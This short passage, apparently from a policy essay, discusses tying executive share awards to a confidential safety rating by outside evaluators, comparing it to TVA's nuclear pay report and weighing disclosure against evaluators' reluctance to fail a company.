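
Tying pay to a secret rating would reveal part of the rating. If an executive lost a share award because of a poor grade, the proxy statement would probably show the loss, much as TVA's pay report showed its nuclear score. A board could disclose this deliberately by telling shareholders each year whether the company had met the safety condition, while keeping the evaluators' report private. Shareholders could then act on the result, and employees could still speak to evaluators in confidence. But evaluators could be reluctant to give a failing grade, knowing it might reduce the company's value by billions of dollars.
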